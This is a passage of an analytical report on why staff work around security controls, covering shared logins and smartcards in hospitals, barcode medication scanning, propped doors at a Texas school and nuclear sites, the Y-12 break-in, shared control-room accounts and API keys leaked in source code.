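The rules that these clinicians evaded protect patients' safety as well as their privacy. Koppel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors ordered medicines for the wrong patient because someone had left a computer open at another patient's record. Timeouts make that mistake less likely. A junior doctor who presses the space bar on six keyboards to prevent timeouts saves her team time but also removes that safeguard.

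### An hour and a half of logging in

One physician complained about a dictation system that locked after five minutes and took a minute to unlock. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in, which at a minute each means about 90 logins. That is possible, since the five-minute timeout and one-minute login allow up to 140 logins in 14 hours, but he would have to log in every nine minutes or so all day, with no break for a meal or a long conversation.

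The NIST employees who kept diaries in 2014 recorded far fewer logins than the physician's complaint implies, and many had expected to record more. Koppel and colleagues heard the complaint but don't report timing him, so his true total may have been well below 90 minutes, though even half as many logins would have taken him 45 minutes.

Security controls can also take up time beyond typing passwords. One hospital's record system blocked users from logging in if they were already logged in elsewhere, and it did not clearly identify the other computer. Nurses there often had to leave their computer carts suddenly. A nurse about to go into surgery might clean her hands and put on her gown, then discover that she was still logged in somewhere. She then had to take the gown off or shout for a colleague outside the sterile area to log her out.

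### Surveys of shared logins

The number of clinicians who admit to sharing logins depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Hassidim, Korach and colleagues expected people to be reluctant to admit sharing their own passwords, so they asked whether a colleague had ever shared one with them. Of the 299 medical staff who answered, 220 (74 percent) said yes, including all 45 residents and 38 of the 66 nurses. The researchers did not ask whether respondents had used the passwords, but most presumably had, since they gave reasons for needing them.

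| Role | Had no account but needed one | Own permissions were too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 77% | 56% |
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute the differences to how the groups work. Medical students in Israel may change departments every week, but getting an account takes a long time. Interns on call take on tasks that their own permissions don't cover. Nurses' duties are more precisely defined, so a hospital can match their permissions to their work more easily, and they can hand anything outside those duties to a doctor. The new recruits at the energy company who borrowed logins until IT set up their own were in a similar position to the students.

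The sample was not random, because the researchers sent the questionnaire to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. They estimated that 2,500 people saw it, so 12 percent answered. If none of the nonrespondents had ever received a colleague's login, the share among all 2,500 would be about 9 percent. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior physician could answer yes because of a login he received as an intern. Because the survey was anonymous and people could name several roles, the researchers could not be sure which reason applied to which career stage.

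For *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments*, Stobert, Barrera and colleagues (2020) surveyed 347 people in Canada, most of them doctors, and 53 percent said they had used another person's login. The researchers describe this as regular use, but they asked only whether people had ever done it. The invitation went to more than 1,500 doctors and nurses, and fewer than a quarter replied.

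In the Canadian survey, 76 percent of respondents used a personal device to help them provide care, and 31 percent of those sent patient information with it. About three quarters said that the hospital's IT department had nothing to do with the device, which suggests that much of this use was shadow IT. Most tried to protect their patients by leaving out identifying details, but 43 percent relied on deleting images afterwards. Some of the energy company's employees made the same mistake with USB sticks. A phone may also have copied the image to an online backup before its owner deleted it.

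Face-to-face interviews gave a very different impression of login sharing at a Dutch hospital. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people and observations of six users. Most interviewees denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. One physician could imagine a busy colleague answering a nurse's phone call about a prescription with "Just fix it, I'm busy". This hospital may well have had less sharing than the others. But sharing clearly violated hospital policy, and it is easier for a physician to admit that in an anonymous questionnaire than to an interviewer.

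### Shared smartcards at Warwick Hospital

Replacing passwords with smartcards doesn't necessarily end sharing. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff may leave their cards for one another just as they pass on passwords. An emergency department in England had already adopted card sharing. E-Health Insider's *South Warwickshire authorises shared smartcard use* (2007) reported that the department had received a new patient administration system in December 2006, and that logging in took 60 to 90 seconds on average. At that speed, 20 logins would take 20 to 30 minutes of a shift. The hospital trust's board decided that this delay was unacceptable and let clinicians share cards.

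The permission covered two computers in a secure area that only the department's clinical staff could enter. Everywhere else in the trust, each person still had to use their own card. The trust argued that national policy allowed teams in emergency departments to work this way. It also promised to review the arrangement once the suppliers had made logging in faster.

The clinicians who shared cards were not breaking their employer's rules, because the board had approved the practice. Approval had some advantages over a secret workaround, since the trust knew which computers were involved, could keep strangers away from them, and had named a condition for reconsidering. But the British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors, objected that shared cards disrupt the record of who has looked at what. Its chairman, James Johnson, called sharing cards "totally unacceptable" in E-Health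 Insider's *BMA chair says smart card policy ‘preposterous’* (2007), but he also said it was "complete nonsense" that doctors had to log in and out of every terminal. He wanted each person to have a device they could press onto a reader.

The trust's acting director of IT reported that the helpdesk had recorded no incidents involving the shared cards. This is weak evidence that nobody misused them, since the system would have attributed any misuse to the card's owner. Hospitals want individual records so that they can trace misuse to the person responsible. Boonstra and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital in The Hague €460,000 in 2019, after more than 80 employees had bypassed the limits on access to a well-known patient's file. Shared logins would have made those employees much harder to identify.

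National policy on the cards was inconsistent. In July 2006 Connecting for Health, the agency in charge of the health service's computer programme, advised that sharing them was misconduct. Hogge (2007), in *South Warwickshire clinicians sharing smart cards*, noted that the agency appeared to back off after the Warwick story, and said that responsibility for patient information ultimately lay with individual trusts and hospitals. By November 2008 the agency was calling card sharing a serious disciplinary offence, according to Digital Health's *CfH condemns smartcard sharing* (2008). It was responding to a poll of more than 300 family doctors by the magazine *Pulse*, in which one in six knew of staff who shared cards and one in 20 had shared their own. Some blamed the time it took to log in. The agency replied that a card took only seconds. That may have been true of its newest software, but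 the reply included no measurement for the computers those doctors were using.

Staff have kept sharing smartcards despite the agency's warnings. Patient.info's *How to prevent smartcard sharing and why it matters*, an undated guide for health service staff, lists delays at the offices that issue cards among the reasons, and mentions that some organisations have dismissed people for serious misuse. The threat of dismissal may deter a doctor who finds her own card inconvenient, but it does not shorten a new receptionist's wait for a card.

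### Single sign-on and emergency access

A third of the emergency staff surveyed by Stobert and colleagues used three accounts on a normal working day, and 43 percent had to log in to every system more than once per shift. Single sign-on, which the researchers at the energy company also recommended, would reduce the number of logins at each computer. But if the one remaining login takes 90 seconds, as it could in Warwick, an emergency doctor may still prefer to use a session that a colleague has left open.

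Heckle (2011), as summarised by Stobert and colleagues, followed the introduction of single sign-on at a hospital and found that most of the difficulties were not technical. Staff were used to getting round logins when they needed to concentrate on a patient, and the new system required them to think about logging in differently. The hospital had to train them extensively before productivity returned to its previous level. Working around the old system had presumably been fairly efficient, so these staff were comparing single sign-on with a workaround rather than with three separate logins.

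Logging out can also be hard to improve. Koppel and colleagues cite Heckle's observation that clinicians left their session open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. The IT staff set up an easy key combination for logging out but did not add it to every machine, so some people pressed the right keys and walked away from a computer that was still logged in. A hospital that buys single sign-on should time logins and count open or borrowed sessions before and after installing it, on the wards as well as in the training room.

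Single sign-on does not help an intern whose account lacks a permission she needs. Hassidim and colleagues propose giving every account an option to perform one action with maximum privileges, with the system notifying a senior physician or the officer responsible for patient privacy when someone uses it. This is a form of break-glass access, which lets authorised users bypass an access control immediately in an emergency, while the organisation logs each use and reviews it afterwards.

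Suppose an intern has to order an urgent medicine at night and her account doesn't allow it. At present she might phone a resident for his password. The order would then appear under his name, and she could use the password again the next night. With the emergency option, she would place the order under her own name, her extra access would end with that order, and a senior doctor would see the order afterwards.

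Hassidim and colleagues did not test this proposal. It could fail if ordinary permissions remain so narrow that interns need the option many times a night, because the senior doctor would probably start approving the notices without reading them. It also would not help the medical students who had no account.

### Barcodes on medicines and wristbands

The benefit of scanning medicine barcodes should be much easier for a nurse to appreciate than the benefit of keeping her password private. Scanning protects a patient she is looking after at that moment, while she may never learn whether sharing her password harmed anyone. Before giving a medicine, she scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's package. The system compares them with the patient's electronic medication record and alerts her to any mismatch. This is meant to confirm that she has the right patient, medicine,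 dose, time and route (by mouth or by injection, for example).

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode medication systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and examined the reasons nurses gave when they overrode the system. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause.

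| What the nurse does | Circumstances | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a medicine without scanning the patient | The wristband is missing or damaged, or the patient is asleep | Wrong patient |
| Takes the scanner into the room but leaves its computer cart outside | The cart is too big or is plugged into a socket | She can't see an alert about the wrong patient |
| Scans one package several times | The dose consists of several packages that look alike | One of them contains a different dose or medicine |
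| Records a medicine as given before the patient has taken it | She has to crush a tablet or set up an infusion first | The patient never takes it |

The causes included crinkled labels, chewed or soaked wristbands, failing batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. Some of these made the rule impossible to follow, since a nurse can't scan a missing wristband. In other cases she could have followed it, but doing so would have been worse for the patient. A nurse at the Dutch hospital told Boonstra and colleagues that she left the cart outside at night because its noise woke people up.

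Nurses also copied wristband barcodes and attached them to doorjambs, clipboards, scanners or rings on their belts. A nurse carrying the codes of two patients, Adams and Brown, could scan a tablet for Adams and then his code, and the system would confirm the match. If she then went to Brown's bed by mistake, nothing would stop her from giving him the tablet, because the system has no information about who is in the bed.

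The system would record a scan of a copied barcode as correct. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medicines and 4.2 percent of patients in December 2005, but those figures exclude scans of copied barcodes. They also include some sensible overrides, such as when the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets and the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram tablet. A hospital that relied on its override rate would blame nurses for some of the pharmacy's problems and miss some of the most dangerous workarounds.

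These problems have persisted as the technology has aged. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites an observational study by Mulac and colleagues as evidence that they remain rampant. It also describes the first nurse its writers watched when they introduced a barcode system. The label on the medicine was smudged, so she copied the label from the electronic ordering system and pasted it in, which bypassed the check. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, found problems with barcodes on medicines and wristbands, inflexible or badly maintained systems, and distractions. Some staff said the extra steps slowed them down, but there were also reports that scanning was faster than paper.

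### Errors that scanning prevents

Despite the workarounds, the barcode system at one academic hospital appears to have prevented many errors. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) compared hospital units before and after they introduced the system. Observers watched staff give medicine 14,041 times. Not counting errors in timing, they recorded errors 11.5 percent of the time without the system and 6.8 percent with it. The rate of errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent.

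These results come from working wards, where some nurses were presumably skipping scans, so they don't depend on perfect compliance. There is some doubt about the cause, because units that introduced the system early may have differed from those that introduced it late. The Hospitalist pointed this out in its review of the study. It also noted that other hospitals might not see the same improvement, since this one already had electronic ordering and barcodes in its pharmacy, and that the study counted potential harm rather than actual injuries. Still, a fall of 41 percent is large, and the system checks for exactly the kind of mistake that became less common.

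### Errors when nurses skip the scan

*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) examined whether skipping scans and other workarounds were linked to errors in Dutch hospitals that already used barcodes. Observers watched nurses give 5,793 medicines to 1,230 patients and recorded workarounds in 66 percent of cases. The most common were not scanning at all (36 percent) and not scanning the patient because there was no wristband (28 percent). Ignoring alerts and scanning medicines incorrectly were less common.

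Errors were more common when nurses used a workaround, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06. The 95 percent confidence interval was 2.49 to 3.78, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the association. The odds of an error are the number of administrations with an error divided by the number without one, so this ratio does not mean that errors were three times as likely. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of properly scanned medicines involved an error, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives a risk of about 25 percent, which is two and a half times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of risks is larger when errors are more common to begin with.

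The workarounds may not have caused the errors. A nurse who has too many patients may skip scans and make mistakes because she is in a hurry. Errors would then be more common among the unscanned medicines even if scanning had no effect. The researchers adjusted their estimate for other factors, but they could only adjust for differences that someone had recorded, and it is hard to record how rushed or tired a nurse is.

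Workload did seem to affect how often nurses used workarounds in these hospitals. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a later analysis of the same 5,793 administrations, found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as between 6 and 10 a.m. It recorded workarounds in 62.7 percent of cases, slightly fewer than the first analysis, and concluded that nurse workload and the number of patients per nurse were the most clearly modifiable factors. A hospital might therefore reduce workarounds by employing more nurses in the evening. If errors then fell, some of the improvement would probably come from having more nurses rather than from the extra scans.

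The compliance budget also predicts the increase over the day. The odds of a workaround were 1.6 times as high between two and six in the afternoon as in the morning, so the rise was gradual. But different nurses usually work in the morning and the evening, and an evening nurse may be only a few hours into her shift, so these figures don't show whether a nurse skips more scans as her shift goes on.

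In the 2018 study, 78 percent of the errors were omissions, where a patient did not receive a medicine that a doctor had ordered. Scanning is better suited to catching the wrong medicine or dose just before a nurse gives it. If a tablet never arrives from the pharmacy, the nurse can neither scan it nor give it, so one missing tablet might count as both a workaround and an error, depending on how the observers recorded it.

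Some omissions could still result from workarounds. A nurse who records a medicine as given before the patient takes it may be called away, and the next nurse will see no reason to offer it. Medicines that no one had ordered made up 8 percent of the errors, and wrong doses made up 6 percent. But a strong association between workarounds and these two kinds of error would be better evidence that skipping the scan is dangerous. A hospital could provide still better evidence by supplying reliable wristbands to some wards before others and comparing their errors.

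Workarounds probably cause some errors, because scanning seems to prevent errors, based on the study by Poon and colleagues, and the Dutch nurses often did not scan. The odds ratio of 3.06 probably overstates how many errors workarounds cause.

The Dutch nurses' workarounds also suggest that people may break security rules even when they care about the rules' purpose. Nurses have good reason to care about giving the right medicine to the right patient, but they still worked around the barcode system most of the time. A nurse who knows her patient well may see little danger in a single missed scan. More training about medication errors might change her mind, but she still couldn't scan a patient whose wristband is missing.

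### Harm from workarounds and harm from delay

Individual cases show more directly that workarounds can hurt patients. Koppel and colleagues describe a doctor who could not find a medicine on the hospital's electronic list and typed the order into a text box instead. He thought his colleagues would see the order, but the box was not visible to them, and the patient lost half his stomach. In another case, a hospital technician used a physician's PIN code to create fake patient reports. This was dishonesty rather than a workaround, but it shows how an employee can misuse someone else's credentials.

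Workarounds often benefit one group of people and endanger another. Nine of the 11 lasting workarounds that Boonstra and colleagues identified were meant to make work smoother, while several put patients at risk. One nurse closed allergy warnings without reading them because they appeared so often. A physician made up data to complete a screen that he had to fill in before he could prescribe. Anyone who later relied on that record would be unable to tell that the entry was invented.

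A safety control can itself create danger. One record system described by Koppel and colleagues would not let clinicians end their session until they had ordered a blood thinner for certain patients, even if those patients were already taking one. The designers had left no safer way to log out, so clinicians ordered a second dose, left the system, then logged in again and cancelled it. A patient who received both doses because the cancellation was delayed could have died.

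Weak security also harms patients. E-Health Insider, now called Digital Health, reports that a cyber attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, led to at least 119 incidents of patient harm, including at least five of "moderate" harm. This is a reason to take hospital security seriously, though it does not mean that a shared password or an open session let the attackers in. Privacy matters too, especially for patients with stigmatized conditions. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings* (2026), a review of research on privacy, describes health workers in Malawi who worried that limited security on mobile devices let the wrong people see records. In Ghana, health workers thought that careless colleagues could reveal that a patient had HIV, tuberculosis or a mental illness.

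Clinicians, however, describe many delays caused by security. The nurse who had to take off her gown lost time before an operation. Koppel and colleagues also heard of a physician who visited a hospital once a month and might spend as long at the help desk replacing an expired password as he did with patients. In the emergency department in Warwick, each login took more than a minute. None of these accounts records how the delay affected a patient. A 90-second delay probably makes no difference to someone with a sprained ankle, but it could matter a great deal to someone who has stopped breathing, and a doctor would be right to treat that patient before logging in.

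A longer timeout reduces one of these harms and increases the other, because it saves the clinician time but leaves the session open longer for the next person. The best length may differ within one hospital. An open session is less dangerous in a locked room where two doctors work than in a corridor where visitors pass and ten nurses share a computer. South Warwickshire limited its exception by location largely for this reason. It could instead have kept individual cards and allowed longer sessions on those two computers, which would have preserved more of the record of who did what.

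Other changes involve no such choice. A waterproof wristband makes it quicker to scan a patient and harder to give her someone else's medicine. A student who gets an account on her first day doesn't need to borrow one.

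## Propped doors at a school and at nuclear sites

Unlike a nurse who lends her login, someone who props a door open can't choose who uses it and may not be there to see who does. Other physical workarounds include leaving gates unlocked, switching off detectors and writing a lock's code on the door, as staff did at some hospital supply rooms. Most of these workarounds save a little time and do no visible harm for years.

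### Robb Elementary School

On 24 May 2022, an attacker killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives published its investigation that July. The school's policy for such attacks called for locked classroom doors, but multiple witnesses said employees often left interior and exterior doors unlocked or propped open, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Uvalde Principal Disputes Report's Charges on Security Lapses*.

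The principal denied that the school had a culture of complacency about security. She called it "unfair and inaccurate" to conclude that she had become complacent herself, and said that a lock had been working. Her denial and the witnesses' accounts could both be true, since staff can leave doors open without the principal's approval or knowledge. The word "often" in the testimony doesn't establish how many doors stood open on a typical day.

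The committee also found that problems at the school had allowed the attacker to enter unobstructed. Unlike the finding about habits, this one requires evidence about the specific doors the attacker used, because general testimony about the school can show only that an unlocked door was likely on any given day. That evidence is needed to show whether someone had propped a door open, forgotten to lock it, or closed it without knowing that the lock was faulty. Reminding staff might help with the first two problems, but a faulty lock would need to be repaired.

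Doors were also only part of what went wrong. In a review published in January 2024, the Justice Department called the police response a "significant failure" and cited poor campus security and a lack of preparation as contributing factors, according to Campus Safety's *DOJ* (2024), a trade magazine article. A locked door delays an attacker until help arrives, so its value depends partly on what the police do when they get there.

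### An open gate and a monitor switched off on Thursdays

Nuclear sites provide better evidence on why people leave doors open. For its report *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001), the General Accounting Office, which examines US government programmes for Congress, visited nine Russian sites where the US Department of Energy had installed security systems. One site left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended during the day. An official there said this let employees come and go without using the gate's combination locks. While the gate was open, the only other controlled access point was at the edge of the site.

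At a second site, the guards did not respond when the auditors set off metal detectors on the way in. A third site had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty while nuclear material remained in older, weaker ones. GAO nevertheless concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft overall.

Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), note that staff at the first site left the entrance open on the very day American auditors came. They take this as a sign that the staff saw nothing wrong with it. The official's frank explanation fits that reading. The official may also have decided that the outer perimeter was enough in daylight.

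When Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, people leaving its vault of weapons-grade material had to walk through two radiation monitors, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. The building next door made medical isotopes, and every Thursday its chimney released enough radiation to trigger the American monitor. So on Thursdays the staff switched that monitor off and relied on the Russian one.

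Switching off the alarm had some logic, because an alarm that goes off for everybody can't identify a thief. The mistake was not replacing it with another check, such as a search by hand. Every employee also knew when it would be off, so anyone planning a theft could wait for Thursday.

Bunn and Sagan mention guards in the United States and Russia who turned off intrusion detectors because they were tired of checking false alarms. Others patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because their shift managers were worried about accidents. On an ordinary night, an accidental shot is more likely than an armed raid, and the manager would have to answer for an accident.

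### False alarms and broken cameras at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that held the uranium. They hammered on its wall and poured blood on it. A single guard arrived after 20 minutes, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight.

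The alarms had gone off as they should. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded. One officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass. Another checked the fences with a movable camera, which the rules allowed only if the camera was locked in position. The protesters were in the picture, but the officer missed them. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months.

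Officers heard the hammering and took it for maintenance. They told investigators that workers often appeared in the dark without warning. The office that supervised plant shifts confirmed that people worked there early in the morning but said there was a process for approving it. The investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.

Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the previous one, and that the guards had apparently become sick of checking them. The inspector general's report is more cautious and gives no count, but includes a senior official's statement that false alarms, together with too many stopgap measures, may have led to complacency. This explanation is plausible, and alarm records could be used to test whether guards responded more slowly or skipped more checks after the new system arrived.

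The false alarms and the broken camera were worse in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old system gave ten false alarms a day and the new one gives a hundred. If a guard has to go out and spend ten minutes checking each one, the daily total rises from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours. With a working camera, a guard can check each alarm in ten seconds, so all hundred take about 17 minutes.

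Guards also learn from experience to expect false alarms. If one real intruder comes every ten years, an increase from 10 to 100 alarms a day lowers the chance that any particular alarm is real from about 1 in 36,500 to 1 in 365,000. A guard who expects to find nothing will almost always be right, and may be right every time for an entire career. People learn to expect the same of other warnings that rarely matter, including the approval prompts that software engineers see. But at a uranium store, even a very small chance of an intruder justifies a ten-minute check.

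The camera stayed broken partly because Y-12 rated its cameras one step below "critical", the level at which the Department of Energy required work to start within 24 hours. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras as critical. Y-12's maintenance workers were also installing $85 million of security improvements without extra staff, and the repair backlog grew. Routine tests checked only that equipment was sending a signal. They missed a broken feature that, according to at least one officer, would have revealed the protesters before they cut the innermost fence.

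Most of this was not circumvention. Leaving the camera on the slower repair list broke no rule, and officers believed they were allowed to use the movable one, so that was ignorance. Supervisors sent the first two responders by mobile phone, which the site's security plans generally prohibited. That may have been a workaround, but the inspector general thought the rules might have been confusing. Phone calls, unlike radio calls, were not recorded, so investigators had an incomplete record of the night. The officer who silenced the alarm without looking is the clearest example of someone defeating a control.

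### How a lapse becomes normal

A locked gate delays the people who use it by seconds, many times a day, and the thief it is meant to stop almost never comes. Employees who close the gate every time see no sign that it did any good, while leaving it open gets them to work sooner with no visible harm. The compliance budget explains why someone in a hurry would leave the gate open, but it explains less well why nobody closes it on a quiet afternoon.

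The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. The term describes a group becoming so used to departing from its own standard that its members no longer notice. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but because those flights had returned safely, they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

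Her idea adds that the standard itself changes. After years of an open gate, staff may have stopped weighing the rule against the effort of following it. New employees learn that an open gate is normal, much as recruits at the energy company learned from their managers to borrow logins. Managers can also normalise a lapse without anyone breaking a rule. When a device failed at Y-12, the site could send an officer to look instead, and one federal official said that such stopgaps could become permanent.

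Bunn and Sagan describe an incident from before the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which an inspector found a guard at an American nuclear facility asleep for more than half an hour. The incident was not treated as a serious problem because no terrorists were attacking at the time, a standard that would excuse any sleeping guard until an attack came.

Replacing the combination locks with quick card readers would test the two explanations. The gate would stay shut if the locks were the whole problem, but some people would still prop it open if leaving it open had become normal. Neither GAO nor Bunn and Sagan report such a trial. Without one, "normalization of deviance" can become a label for any lapse that people tolerated before a disaster. For example, a shortage of maintenance workers explains much of the growing repair backlog at Y-12, even though the backlog looks like drift.

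Drills can supply some of the feedback that real life doesn't, if they aren't rigged. According to Bunn and Sagan, managers at Wackenhut, the company that guarded Y-12, told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance up to 2003. The inspector general gave a milder account in the summary of its 2004 investigation, reporting that the results of one test may have been compromised and that investigators had received information about improper conduct going back to the mid-1980s. A rigged drill could be worse than no drill because it gives managers a reason to stop worrying.

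### Lapses where nothing happened

After a disaster, investigators search the site thoroughly but seldom search similar sites where nothing happened. If staff hypothetically propped doors open at 70 out of 100 schools, an investigator would have a 70 percent chance of finding the habit at a school that was attacked, even if it had no influence on where the attacker went. The testimony about Robb Elementary therefore can't show that its staff were more careless than those at other schools.

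Leaving a school door open can be dangerous even if most schools do it, because an attacker could walk in. But if the lapse is that common, new staff or sterner reminders at one school will probably achieve little. Self-locking doors that staff can open easily would be more promising.

GAO's visits are useful because no disaster prompted them, and the auditors still found problems at three of the nine sites. The sample is small, and three may be an undercount because staff can tidy up before showing visitors around. Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their guide can't show how common such lapses are. They say that nuclear power facilities do not routinely violate security rules, but they give no figures.

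Before the break-in, senior officials considered Y-12 one of the higher-performing sites in the weapons complex, and an assessment in May 2012 found a high probability of detecting intruders. Afterward, the inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude". Hindsight may explain some of the change in tone, since an officer who silenced an alarm without looking would probably have attracted no attention on any other night.

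The earlier praise was weak evidence, though. The site's quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and the May review covered only the alarm system, which did detect the protesters. Managers also received a daily list of faulty equipment and could have worked out the faults' combined effect without a break-in, but they never did.

An organisation's response to an incident can also make the next workaround more likely. For example, if a site responds to an open gate by adding a second combination lock, its employees will have more reason to prop the gate open. Bunn and Sagan observe that organisations add rules after each incident and end up with some that are needless or too complex. They quote Roger Johnston, a security researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, whose guess is that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful.

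Y-12 reduced some of the burden on its guards after the break-in. It introduced features meant to cut false alarms and moved its cameras to the critical list within 24 hours. One of the repaired cameras broke again within days.

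## Engineers in control rooms and software teams

Control-room operators and software engineers often understand the dangers of their systems better than the people who write the security rules, so when they work around a control, more training about the risk is unlikely to change much. A reminder might help guards, who may stop believing in intruders after checking thousands of false alarms.

### Shared accounts in control rooms

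Operational technology is computing equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the opening and closing of valves in a chemical plant. Some operators run it through one login shared by everyone on the shift. The display has to stay on day and night, so whoever arrives next carries on in the same session. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), NIST's advice on protecting such equipment, mentions a password written on the wall beside an operator's station.

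Security controls that suit an office can be dangerous in a control room. Suppose pressure is rising in a tank, and the operator who has to open a valve finds her screen locked. Wearing gloves, she mistypes the password three times, and the system refuses further attempts for 15 minutes. This rule stops thieves from guessing passwords, and in an office it would occasionally delay someone, but here the plant could lose the tank while she waits.

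Stouffer and colleagues recommend access systems that are highly reliable, add little delay and don't interfere with operators' routine or emergency duties. They also say that locks and fences should keep staff out of hazardous places without stopping them from carrying out emergency procedures.

If a plant sets up one account for each shift, operators can share it without breaking a rule, just as clinicians in Warwick could share smartcards. But the system's records show only that somebody on the shift gave a command. A locked control room and an accurate staff roster narrow down who it was. Stouffer and colleagues note that plants often rely on physical barriers where old equipment can't support modern logins.

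Individual cards are harder to copy than a password on a wall, and an operator will notice if hers is missing. But anyone holding the card can use it unless the system also requires a PIN. Fingerprint readers have trouble with gloves and industrial chemicals, and may reject an authorized operator at a critical moment. Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to arrange temporary access for operators who lose their cards, and to consider what happens if the card system depends on the office network. A plant could also leave the display running and let the incoming operator tap a card to change the name on the record. That would take a second or two, so operators would have little reason to share a login.

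The guide is advice, not a study of operators, so it can't show how common shared accounts are or whether operators stop using them when they get cards.

### Passwords and keys in source code

Programs need credentials too. One that sends text messages through a phone company's service, for example, usually supplies an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Suppose a developer wants to test such a program on a Friday afternoon. She could keep the key in a separate, protected store, but she would first have to request access. Pasting the key into the code takes five seconds, so she does that and plans to remove it on Monday.

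On Monday she forgets and publishes the whole project. She notices a minute later and deletes the key, but anyone can still retrieve it from the project's history. To be safe, she has to cancel the key and get a new one.

If a software engineer's employer forbids keys in code, pasting one in is a workaround, but accidentally publishing it is a slip. Faster access to the protected key store would reduce the need for the workaround, and an automatic scan before publication could catch the key whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

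In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) made an early large-scale measurement of such leaks on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They scanned newly published files for almost six months in 2017 and 2018, and also searched a snapshot of 13 percent of GitHub's open-source repositories (project folders). More than 100,000 repositories contained secrets. Developers leaked thousands of new ones every day, and most stayed visible for weeks or longer.

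The true number was probably higher, because Meli and colleagues searched only for private cryptographic keys and keys with recognisable formats from 11 platforms. They left out passwords, which can look like any other text. Some of the keys they counted were harmless, though, such as ones developers had made for a test.

These counts are hard to interpret. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports that a more recent scan found 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 open-source Android projects, 19.2 percent of those scanned. That is more than 1,200 per affected project, far more than anyone would paste in by hand. Almost all were "generic" API keys, a loosely defined category, and Meli and colleagues had warned that scanners using loose patterns often mistake harmless strings for secrets. Cloud passwords and keys turned up disproportionately in automatically generated files, so some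 developers may never have decided to put a secret there. The 19.2 percent is more informative than the total, but it may also include false alarms. The two scans covered different projects and kinds of secret, so they don't show whether the problem has grown.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey by Krause and colleagues in which 30.3 percent of developers had encountered such a leak. The paper also describes a newer route for leaks through "skills", which are sets of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Developers may write a password into the instructions in ordinary English, where existing scanners don't check for it.

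Neither scan shows whether a developer was in a hurry or didn't know that the history was public. The best recent evidence on software engineers' own reasons for workarounds concerns AI assistants that ask for permission.

### Access to live systems

Credentials for live systems, the ones customers are using, are the most damaging. An employer can arrange access to these systems so that engineers have less reason to keep a spare password. The employer first gives each person only the permanent permissions her job regularly requires, a principle known as least privilege. A colleague can approve temporary access to anything else within minutes. If no colleague answers, the engineer can use break-glass access, the kind of emergency route that Hassidim and colleagues proposed for hospital interns.

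Suppose a shop's payment page fails at three in the morning. The engineer on call can read the error messages and restart the page with her ordinary permissions, but the cause is a wrong setting in the customer database, which she isn't allowed to change. She sends the exact command to a second engineer on call, who reads and approves it, and her extra access expires an hour later. If he had slept through the message, she could have used the emergency route, which would have alerted the team and recorded each command for another engineer to check in the morning. In a company with neither option, she would have good reason to keep an administrator's password from the last failure.

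If approvals take a day, engineers will ask for permanent permissions they rarely need. An emergency route that depends on the company's main login system is useless when that system fails. Frequent emergency logins, like shared passwords, can show a manager that permissions are too narrow, but only if staff aren't punished for using the emergency route properly.

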